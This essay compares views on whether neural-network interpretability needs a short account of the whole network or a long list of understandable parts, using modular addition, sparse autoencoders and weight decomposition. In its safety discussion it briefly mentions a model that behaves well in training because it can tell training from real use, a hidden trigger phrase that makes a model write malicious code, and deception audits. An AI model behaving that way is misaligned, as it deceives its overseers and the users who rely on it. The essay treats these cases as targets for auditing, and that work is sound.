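# Does useful interpretability need a short account of the whole network, or only parts that can each be understood?

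## What is being explained, and what "short" and "local" mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the computations the trained network performs, and in most cases they do not know what those computations are. Interpretability researchers try to recover them from the numbers inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. It defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

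That definition leaves open how long an explanation may be. It might be possible to describe a network with billions of weights in a few pages, or only with a catalogue of ten million parts, each of which makes sense by itself. Researchers disagree about whether the catalogue would amount to understanding and whether it would be good enough for safety work. They also use "short" and "local" in several senses, so some of the disagreement is only about words.

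### Inside a network

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction here is a fixed pattern across many neurons, which can be present more or less strongly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result that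 matches the list for "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty each have a direction.

Features rarely match neurons one to one, and in large language models many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network learned to represent only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it represented more than two, because features that seldom occur together rarely interfere with each other.

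The usual tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers record a layer's activations on many texts, then train a second network to express each record as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, called the dictionary. A penalty during training keeps most entries at zero on any given text. To interpret an entry, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. One entry, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A larger and sparser dictionary reproduces the activations more accurately, but Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the limit, it would have one entry for every data point, which they judge clearly less interpretable.

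A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out one piece of computation. Researchers also draw circuits between larger components, such as whole layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple circuit, the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and reaches "Michael" again, an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". A second attention head, in a later layer, matches the new "Michael" against that mark and copies "Jordan" as the likely next word. The same two steps work for any repeated pair, including random strings.

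### Length in bits

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed language. If that language is a programming language, the shortest description of a thing is the shortest program that produces it, and the length of that program is called the thing's Kolmogorov complexity. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss et al., 2024) illustrates this with two strings of N digits. A string of N ones needs only a command to print "1" N times, and that command's length grows with the logarithm of N. A random string has no pattern, so the shortest program has to contain the whole string. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but any file compressor gives an upper limit on it.

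The minimum description length principle applies the same idea to choosing between models of some data. It recommends the model M that minimizes H(D | M) + C(M), where C(M) is the length of the model and H(D | M) is the number of bits needed to record the data D once the model is known. A lookup table does badly by this standard. It reduces H(D | M) to zero, but the table is as long as the data, so the total does not change, as DeMoss and colleagues observe.

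### A table, a rule and a network

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 is 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Each entry in the full table of answers is obvious, but each takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to write, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule takes one line: add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

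Researchers have used this task as a test case for years. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on 30% of the pairs and worked out how it computes the answers. The layer sizes they give imply about 227,000 weights, or 7.3 million bits at 32 bits per weight. A record of what just the 512 hidden units in its main processing layer do on every pair, at the step where the network gives its answer, would take far more bits than the weights.

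| What one might write down | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| The rule, as a Python program that prints the table | under 500 |
| The table of all 12,769 answers | 87,000 |
| The weights of the network | 7.3 million |
| The activations of the 512 hidden units on every pair | 209 million |

So "the explanation is shorter than what it explains" can mean at least three things, because the explanation may be shorter than the weights, the input-output behaviour, or the full record of the computation on a dataset. Being shorter than the weights is a very weak test for this network, because a table of its answers is more than eighty times shorter than the weights and contains no information about how the network works.

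With language models, the order of the first two reverses. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows 2.5 billion inputs of two pieces each, and a table listing the most likely next piece for each input would take about 39 billion bits. A small language model with 67 million weights takes about 2 billion bits. Its weights are a compressed description of its behaviour, so an explanation can be much shorter than a table of that behaviour and still be longer than the network.

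The one-line rule is not what the network computes, either. Nanda and colleagues found that it places each number on a circle. For a handful of frequencies w, it turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combines them with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets a score built from terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). Every such term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer. At a wrong answer the terms for different frequencies tend to cancel. Five frequencies do nearly all the work. A formula with just those five accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, a figure for what this field calls coverage: the share of a model's behaviour or computation that an explanation accounts for. Deleting all the other frequencies slightly improved the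 network's performance, and deleting the five reduced it to chance.

Other networks produce the same kind of table with a different algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the "pizza" algorithm, which differs from the "clock" algorithm just described. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle and then doubles the angle of the result. The average of two nearly opposite points lies close to the centre, so at any one frequency the signal for such pairs is weak, and the network needs other frequencies to compensate. An account of the table alone does not show which algorithm a network uses. How much that matters depends on the level of detail someone wants, and according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), work from 2025 described the known addition algorithms within a single mathematical scheme.

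Suppose one person has the table and another has only the rule. Both can answer any of the 12,769 questions, but they would use different methods to check whether any number other than 0 gives 0 when added to itself. "No such number exists" is a small example of an absence claim, a claim that no input in a stated range makes a model show a stated behaviour. The person with the table checks 112 entries and finds none, while the person with the rule reasons that twice the number would have to be 113, which is odd. The same argument works for every other odd modulus, none of which the table covers.

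But the reader of the table has an advantage if the table records what a trained network answered, because it then includes the network's mistakes. The rule describes correct addition, so we can't apply the argument about odd numbers to a network until someone has shown that the network follows the rule on every pair. As the sum in the minimum description length principle suggests, we can combine the two by writing down the rule and then listing the exceptions. Each exception takes about 20 bits, roughly 14 to identify the pair and 7 to give the answer. A network with a few dozen mistakes would still have a short description, but only someone who had found the mistakes could write it.

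Opinions differ on how much the table explains. Yip and colleagues describe running a layer on every possible input as a null interpretation that provides "zero understanding" of how the layer works inside. They measure understanding by how little computation it takes to verify a claim about the layer's behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction for the network itself, which no longer depends on the cases it memorised once it has found the principle behind many facts.

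There is evidence that this can happen outside toy networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Knowing this mechanism gives some reason to trust the model on sums nobody has tried, provided that the model keeps using it and that it keeps controlling the answer. These conditions are needed because, as before, someone can know a rule without knowing that the network follows it.

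We can't tell from the number of weights whether a network contains something like a table or something like a rule. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied soon answered all its training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. It became nearly perfect on those too only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The number of weights was the same before and after. DeMoss and colleagues looked for the difference by rounding and simplifying the weights as far as the network's performance allowed, then compressing them. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. When the raw weights were compressed in the ordinary way, the size barely changed, because most of what had to be stored was noise left over from training.

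### Three senses of "local"

An explanation may be local because it covers one run, for example by explaining why the network answered 7 when given 100 and 20. It may cover one component on all inputs, as when Nanda and colleagues found that most hidden units in their network each deal with a single frequency. Or it may cover one behaviour, such as closing brackets in computer code, across all the components involved and all the inputs that require it.

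Writers disagree about which of these senses to call "local". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses the word only for explanations of single predictions, and classes the understanding of components as global interpretability "on a modular level". Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can approximate a model's average performance on a task well and still be a poor guide to any individual example, so an account of one behaviour need not explain each run. Elhage and colleagues warn that an understanding that holds only on a narrow range of inputs is unlikely to support safety claims, which have to hold on the full range and beyond it.

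A local account can be longer than a global one. A complete trace of one run through a large model would list billions of multiplications, while the rule for modular addition covers every run in a line. Some recent methods try to make the account of each run short. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the description length of its behaviour per data point, over the training data. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, pursue the same aim in a language model with 67 million weights. They split the weights into many simple pieces, of which the model needs only a small fraction on any one input, and they expect the short accounts of single runs to add up to an account of the whole. They title one section "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind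 of description?" The kind matters because a description that is short for every input can still be very long in total, if different inputs need different pieces.

### An early form of the dispute

The disagreement is older than sparse autoencoders. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated two things people meant when they called a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, or can take an input and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this distinction to sort its models.

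Lipton also distinguished between being able to hold a whole model in mind and being able to follow each run of it, and counted both as forms of simulatability. A person can follow a decision tree through the twenty yes-or-no questions it asks about a single case, but the whole tree can have a million end points, too many to hold in mind. Lipton therefore denied that familiar model types are inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

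Decomposability also calls for caution, because a part can have a plain meaning that depends on the other parts. In a simple statistical model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Still, decomposability may be the only option for anything too big to simulate. Elhage and colleagues value it because it lets people reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads", and they hope for a way to list every feature in a network.

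Several positions have grown out of this. On the compression view, an explanation gives understanding only to the extent that it is shorter than what it explains. On the enumerative view, a complete list of individually understandable features is enough for safety claims, however long the list is. People who hold the microscope view find it useful to be able to inspect any chosen part or any single run, even without an account of the whole. The 12,769 sums are few enough that nobody has to choose between the table and the rule. For a large language model, the table is too long to write out, and nobody has found the rule. What does someone need in order to find a harmful behaviour in such a model, or to promise that it will never occur?

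## The case that understanding is compression

A trained network gives sensible answers to inputs outside its training data because the world has patterns, and training has built some of them into the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this ability to generalise as what interpretability researchers should explain. The compression view follows from this in three steps.

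The argument's first step is the claim that understanding something means understanding its regularities. If a network memorises random labels, the only way to explain why one picture got a "7" and another a "2" is to read out the list. The second step is that finding a regularity is the same as finding a shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of an idealised pendulum. One equation and the starting conditions can replace any number of readings of its position, whereas readings from a random noise generator have no shorter replacement. The third step connects this with understanding. Citing the philosopher Wilkenfeld's "Understanding as compression" (2019), they hold that people understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that compresses the observations and from which they could reproduce the data or predict new data. On this view, an explanation as long as the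 thing it explains captures no regularity and so gives no understanding.

The claim about regularities is the easiest to doubt. Language models also store facts that follow no rule, such as the birthdays of minor politicians, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may have memorised some answers or may fall back on "bags of faulty heuristics". A defender can reply that a birthday is something to look up, not to understand. That seems right, but a fact that can only be looked up can still matter. If training left a model with a secret phrase that makes it write malicious code, the phrase might be as arbitrary as a birthday, but an auditor would care about it more than about everything the model has learned about grammar.

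The view appeals partly because it helps researchers choose between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, describes two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations that both looked valid but were inconsistent with each other. If both fit the evidence, we might prefer the simpler one, but "simpler" can mean that an explanation has fewer entities (parsimony), takes fewer bits (conciseness), or has lower Kolmogorov complexity. Parsimony is a poor guide here because a single neuron and an entire layer can each count as one entity. People who hold the compression view usually count bits.

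### Length against accuracy

The shortest possible explanation is a blank page, so length can't be the only standard. The minimum description length principle adds the cost of what the explanation gets wrong:

total length = C(M) + H(D | M)

Here M is the explanation, D is a record of what the network did, and H(D | M) is again the information needed to fill in what M leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* reaches nearly the same formula by starting from the physicist David Deutsch's argument that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that one can't adjust them freely to fit awkward facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi subtract the explanation's complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, which gives the sum above with the sign reversed. They call an explanation hard to vary if every small edit lowers this quantity.

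Lee Sharkey's 2024 research agenda followed the three steps given earlier, from parts to hypotheses to tests. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) addresses the first step, where the trade-off between a description's length and its accuracy is easiest to measure. The weights are at one end of that trade-off because they describe the network perfectly but at great length.

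In practice, researchers often choose how much error to accept and look for the shortest description that stays within that limit. This is reasonable for most purposes, but less so for safety, because the shortest such description will usually leave out a behaviour that appears on one input in a billion. Omitting it adds almost nothing to the average error.

### A dictionary with one entry per data point

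Sharkey and colleagues described the limiting case that most strongly motivates the compression view, a dictionary with a copy of every activation record in the dataset. It meets both of a sparse autoencoder's training goals perfectly, since exactly one entry is active on each input and the reconstruction has no error. But nobody learns anything from it, because it only repeats the dataset.

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for a measure that would reject this dictionary. They treated the autoencoder as a way to send activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once, and then, for each token (a word or piece of a word), transmits which entries are active and how strongly. If L₀ entries out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token needs at most about

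L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits, because log₂ D bits are enough to pick out one entry. For a published autoencoder on the eighth layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

For the sparse extreme, they imagined a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They report that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they multiplied two numbers that their own formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is more than the ordinary dictionary needs but less than sending the raw activations takes. Message length alone is therefore a weak argument against the extreme case.

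The better argument is based on the length of the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave this length out because the number of bits it adds per token shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. That is true if the dictionary has a fixed size, but a dictionary with one entry per data point grows as fast as the data. The table shows what happens with a billion tokens if each number in the dictionary also takes 7 bits.

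| How to record the layer | Message, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 |
| 25,000 entries, 65 active | 1,405 | 0.13 |
| One entry for each token | 37 | 5,376 |

The last dictionary moves nearly all the bits from the message into the dictionary itself, so the total does not shrink. The comparison makes the ordinary dictionary look slightly better than it is, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two reconstruct them exactly.

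Ayonrinde and colleagues removed that difference in an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained autoencoders of many sizes and compared only those that reached the same reconstruction error, 0.0150. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries had long descriptions because each image needed many numbers, and their entries looked like small fragments or points. Very wide dictionaries also had long descriptions, because identifying the active entry took many bits, and their entries looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate width, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The shortest description was also the one a person would find natural, which is encouraging, but this is one simple dataset and the judgement about strokes comes from looking at pictures.

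Description length also gives a rule for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries: A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, so it always has a lower sparsity penalty, but it gives a shorter description only sometimes. If A and B occur independently, the two-entry dictionary needs 0.94 bits per input and the three-entry one needs 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-entry dictionary needs only 0.69 bits, so splitting shortens the description.

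A sparsity penalty also discourages hierarchies, even when they give a shorter description. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Using an entry for "animal", followed by one for "bird" when needed, takes 1.5 bits per input on average, while using separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" takes 1.62. The penalty still favors the separate entries, because the hierarchy needs two active entries whenever an input mentions a bird.

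### Dividing up the weights

A dictionary describes activations, but the computation that produces them depends on the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) therefore applied the same principle to the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), from the same line of work, argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

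The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* divides a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. The network must need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component must be as simple as possible, meaning it spans few layers and few independent directions. For each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top few, and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's.

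One test used the small network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. Standard ways of factoring its weight matrix can find at most two pieces. The new method found all five, and their directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, though their sizes were about 11% too small. In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had learned to compute 100 functions, so neurons had to take part in several functions. The method found a component for each function. The output changed little when the researchers switched off half the components but kept those responsible for the current input. When they switched off the responsible ones too, the error grew a great deal. Some components also partly computed a second function.

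Each of these components took as much memory as the whole network, so the method was impractical for large networks. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used much smaller components. Each belongs to a single weight matrix, reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. They also trained a second network to predict which components are not needed for a given input, and checked its predictions by weakening those components by random amounts to see whether the output stayed the same.

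The equivalent of the useless dictionary here would be to invent, for every data point, a component that reproduces the network's output on that point, and to declare all other components unnecessary there. Each input would need only one component and every output would be right, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), working on a language model with 67 million weights, exclude this solution by requiring the output to stay right when any combination of the unnecessary components is removed. Invented components left on where they don't belong would add their own effects and spoil the output. Nobody can try every combination, so the researchers used an adversary, a search procedure that looks for the most damaging one.

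The result passed a direct test for splitting, in which Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to the method over an eightfold range. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces throughout. By contrast, transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly every entry available, whether there were 4,000 or 32,000.

The main decomposition has 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 are needed at each position in a text. Each piece is two lists of numbers, totaling 1,536 numbers for an attention matrix and 3,840 for any other matrix, so the full set takes between 15 and 38 million numbers. The matrices it describes hold 28 million, so the account of the whole network is not clearly shorter than the network. The compression is in the account of each run, because the 205 pieces for a single position take less than a million numbers,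 or at most 3% of the weights.

Keeping only the necessary pieces also made the model less accurate. Its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Giving the adversary more time to search made the model's predictions diverge much further from the original's, with the divergence growing from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit faint noise in circuits that are practically idle, and a description that included all that noise would no longer be short. They also say that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short account of the computation, and that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a piece is.

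When Bushnaq and colleagues announced this work, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, give a reason to doubt this. They tested the method on one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model judge saw four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. For pieces from the adversarial method, the judge scored 37% on GPT-2, but only 20% and 22% on the much larger Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. For pieces from Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations, it scored 68%, 62% and 57%.

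Cao and colleagues, a rival team, ran this test on one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all the matrices in their model together. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement about removing pieces in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects. Their pieces are easier to read, but without that requirement the method lacks its main safeguard against a disguised lookup table.

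*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to recover only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, which takes much less computing than decomposing the whole model. It argues that a partial decomposition can still be useful. The paper keeps the preference for short descriptions but drops the aim of describing everything, which brings it close to the microscope view.

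### Which length counts

Suppose researchers train a network half the size that performs nearly as well. Its weights take half as many bits, so they seem to have made progress if length is the standard, but the smaller network is just as hard to understand. A dictionary usually has more entries than the layer it describes has neurons, and it loses some accuracy, so it is unclear why it should count as the shorter description.

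Defenders of the view answer that an explanation should compress everything the network does on every input in its dataset, rather than its weights, because a network in superposition does different computations depending on which features are present. A record of all those computations would be far larger than the network, so even a full ten-terabyte manual for a ten-terabyte model could greatly compress what the model does on its training data. To compress anything, the manual has to reuse the same parts across many inputs, so that it grows slowly as the dataset grows, instead of adding a new entry for each input.

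On this view, training a smaller network doesn't count as understanding because it doesn't shorten the explanation. If a network with half as many hidden units learned the same modular addition algorithm, its weights and the record of its activations would both take fewer bits. The explanation in terms of five frequencies would stay the same length, because it describes what the network does with the numbers, not how many units it uses.

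This seems to me a good answer to the objection as stated, but it leaves two difficulties.

One difficulty with treating understanding as compression is that the length of an account depends on which parts it may use. An account in terms of features is short only if each feature counts as a basic term that needs no further description. If any computer program may serve as the account, the shortest one might look nothing like the network. Researchers therefore restrict the permitted parts to directions, dictionary entries or pieces of weight matrices, and much of the result depends on that restriction. The other difficulty is that the account also depends on the dataset. Leaving out a mechanism that never becomes active on the data adds no bits to the description, so an account can be short and accurate for every text in the training set and contain nothing about a trigger phrase that appears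 in none of them.

A different complaint is that people who ask how cars work want to know how a combustion engine works, not to see a list of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla. On this analogy, the trade-off between a description's length and its accuracy is a side issue, and interpretability researchers should look for the equivalent of the engine.

The reply is again that the complaint uses the wrong length. The blueprint corresponds to the weights, but the longest explanation of a car is a frame-by-frame account of all its parts in motion. A 17th-century scholar who knew that a spark can jump a small gap and that petrol expands when it burns could check this account step by step and would be convinced that the car moves. The remaining problem would be that the account is too long to hold in mind. For a neural network, the equivalent is a trace of every arithmetic step on every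 training input. We already understand each step, so what remains is to shorten the trace. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a finding by Chan and colleagues that supports this choice of length, namely that a better understanding of a model led to shorter proofs about its performance.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. *Evaluating Explanations* measures the length of an explanation relative to a background theory, which is what the reader already knows. The principle of the engine belongs in that background. Once a reader has learned it, the description of every car is shorter. But a mechanic can't determine from the principle alone whether the brakes on one particular Corolla are faulty, and a safety audit is usually about one particular AI model.

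### The ZIP file

A program such as ZIP can shorten a file of weights, but nobody would claim to understand a network because they had zipped it. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* credits this objection to a writer who posts as jake_mendel. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a zipped file doesn't necessarily give more understanding than the original, but answer that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. This defence is nearly circular, because it uses understanding to pick out the compressions that are supposed to explain what understanding is.

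A comment below the post on codes suggests that ZIP saves space because the standard 32-bit number format is inefficient for trained weights, which roughly follow a bell curve. The format uses 8 bits for the rough size of each number, where about 2.5 would do. An ideal compressor could therefore shrink a file of random bell-curve numbers by about a sixth, even though there is nothing in it to understand. Another comment gives an example of structure that ZIP would miss. The matrix with rows (0.587785, −0.809017) and (0.809017, 0.587785) is a rotation by 54 degrees, so a single number describes it, although its four entries look arbitrary.

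The distinction between weights and behaviour also answers part of the objection, but not all of it. To find out what a zipped network does on an input, someone has to unzip it and run it, and the trace of that run is as long as before. But the trace could be zipped too. The modular addition network's record of activations would probably shrink, and the result would be as unreadable as any other zipped file.

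*You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* proposes that understanding requires easy access to each part of what is known, as well as a short description of the whole. Someone who understands a system can answer a question about one part without going through everything they know, whereas someone reading an ordinary ZIP file may have to unpack a long stretch to recover one item. The post compares this kind of understanding with locally decodable codes, which let a reader recover any bit of a message by looking at only a few bits of its encoded form. If the reader may look at only two bits, the code's length must grow exponentially with the message's length, and a standard code turns 20 bits into about a million. The post suggests that a similar limit may apply to how short an explanation can be while remaining accessible.

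The analogy doesn't support that conclusion. Locally decodable codes are long because they store information redundantly, so that they still work when part of the encoded message is damaged. An interpretability researcher has an intact file, so a better comparison is succinct data structures, which store data in close to the smallest possible space and still allow quick answers. Suppose we often want to know how many ones come before a given position in a string of a million bits. We can store a running count after every thousand bits, which adds about 20,000 bits, or 2%. To answer any question, we read one count and at most a thousand bits. Similarly, a compressor can divide a file into blocks and unpack only the relevant one, though this makes the compressed file somewhat larger. A short encoding can therefore allow quick access, at least for simple questions like these.

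Quick access isn't enough either. If a file of weights were zipped in small blocks, we could look up any weight instantly, but the number would mean nothing to us. In another comment on the post, someone asks why the parts of an explanation should match the parts of the original file. A physicist's equation for a moving body has no part that corresponds to the 500th reading of its position. The equation is also very short, but finding where the body will be can take a long calculation, so even with a readable description, answering the questions people care about may be slow.

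Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together is just the explanation of each one. A ZIP file clearly fails this condition. Without it, a reader would have to consider how features combine, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has 312 million pairs. The condition helps greatly to make an explanation readable, but it is separate from length, so someone could accept it and still deny that the list of features has to be short.

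A shorter description can be harder to read. A perfectly compressed file looks like noise to a reader without the decoder, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. The shortest description of a network might be like this. Supporters of the compression view therefore need short descriptions in terms that people can learn, and no one yet knows whether large networks have them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

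## The case for listing or inspecting parts

The enumerative view can do without a short description, because it allows the list of features to be longer than the network itself.

The argument for listing a network's parts begins with the limits of testing. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, Anthropic researcher Chris Olah pointed out that developers can test for the safety problems they anticipate, but not for the ones nobody has thought of. A model might also behave well during training because it has learned to tell training from real use. Programmers find unexpected faults in ordinary software by reading the code, and Olah hoped that auditors could learn to read networks the same way.

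### Saying "for all"

Elhage and colleagues turned this hope into a plan. They want to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Machine learning usually deals with average performance on a dataset, as Olah (2023) notes in *Interpretability Dreams*, but a claim with "never" in it covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the data. Nobody can check every input, but a network has a limited number of features, so someone with a complete list of them could make statements that begin "for all features". Elhage and colleagues regard being able to make such statements as a significant step toward showing that certain types of circuit don't exist. They also hope the list would catch problems that nobody had thought to look for, because it would in a sense cover everything the network does.

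The simplest such statement would be that the model has no feature for deceptive behaviour. In a footnote, they concede that this isn't quite what they want, because a model that represents the world will represent the bad things in it. It needs some notion of deception to summarise *Othello* or recognise a phishing email. They suggest a subtler claim, that all the features for deceptive behaviour "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". For example, an auditor might try to show that these features help the model follow a plot but don't affect its reports to users about its own work.

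With the footnote, the claim is about the connections between features, so a list of features is no longer enough for the auditor to check. A short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives some support for this emphasis. In it, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later features predict whether changing that feature will change the model's behaviour.

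To interpret a connection between two neurons, an auditor has to know what each neuron represents. Suppose a neuron for "female" excites a neuron for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor". Olah expects an auditor to call this bias. But if a neuron that responds to wheels, women and trees excites one that responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls, the connection is hard to interpret. Superposition matters so much to the plan because it produces mixed neurons like these. Without it, each feature could have its own neuron, and listing the neurons would be enough.

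Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to list a model's features despite superposition. Developers could train models without superposition, researchers could find the overlapping directions after training, or they could combine the two approaches. A penalty on activations removes superposition from toy models but makes them perform worse. Performance would probably drop a lot in a language model, because superposition makes room for very rare features, such as one for a minor public figure who comes up less than once in a million tokens. Sparse autoencoders find the directions after training, so they don't change the model's performance.

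Olah proposed checking that the list is right with something like a proof by induction. The auditor has a theory of what every feature does. For each feature, the auditor assumes the theories about the previous layer are right and shows that the weights combine that layer's features into this one. A car detector, for instance, should have positive weights from a wheel detector at the bottom of the picture, because cars have wheels at the bottom. If every step holds, the account is right from the first layer to the last.

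The strongest point in favour of the enumerative view is that the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, because each step of the proof involves only a few parts. But when Olah proposed the method, researchers were far from being able to apply it to a language model. The best-understood network at the time was the image classifier InceptionV1, and researchers had worked out about 30% of its neurons. The largest circuit they had reverse engineered had around 50,000 weights. Two years later, Olah still called the plan "vague" and "highly speculative". Critics doubt that any list will be complete, and that harm will always show up in parts that can be named.

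### Why look for parts at all

Features are useful because a layer has too many possible patterns of activation to interpret each one directly. The GPT-2 layer in the earlier comparison of dictionaries has 768 activations. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be 2⁷⁶⁸ patterns, or about 10²³¹, and nobody could learn what each one means. If the same layer divides into 25,000 features that each have their own meaning, 25,000 explanations are enough to read any pattern. This works only if a feature means the same thing whichever other features are active, a condition that Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity.

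*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering ordinary software. A computer's memory, like a network, can be in an astronomical number of states, but people can still understand a program because its memory divides into variables and they can work out what each one stands for. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are, and a weight in a network is likewise meaningless until someone has interpreted its input and output. Olah thinks a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he finds the idea of a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

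Real photographs can vary in a great many independent ways, because almost any object could enter almost any picture from any side. This makes it hard to simplify the problem by studying only real inputs, even if they occupy only a small part of the space. Olah once worked on this idea and gave it up.

Olah disagrees with people who want interpretability to give "a short explanation". Operating systems are enormous, and people eventually understand many of them. Olah expects that understanding a network will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. But Olah also says that code is useful because it describes a program's behaviour without listing an exponential number of cases. A long list of features is likewise far shorter than a list of everything the network does, but so are the weights, which nobody can read. The list is an improvement on the weights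 because its entries mean something to a reader, and its length matters little.

### A large but organised database

Breaking a network into features avoids the need to understand exponentially many states one by one, but there might be too many features as well. Olah hopes to find some organisation among the features that makes them easier to understand. A database can have a huge number of entries and still be understandable because the entries follow a structure.

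The simplest structure of this kind is a feature family, a group of features that do the same job for different values of some variable. Image classifiers have families of detectors for the same shape at different angles, sizes or colours. The weights that connect two families often follow the same pattern, so someone who understands the connection at one angle can predict it at the others. Language models seem to have families too. Olah cites neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 1,000 words in each of 50 languages, the full list would have 50,000 entries, but a reader could replace it with one sentence plus a list of the words and a list of the languages.

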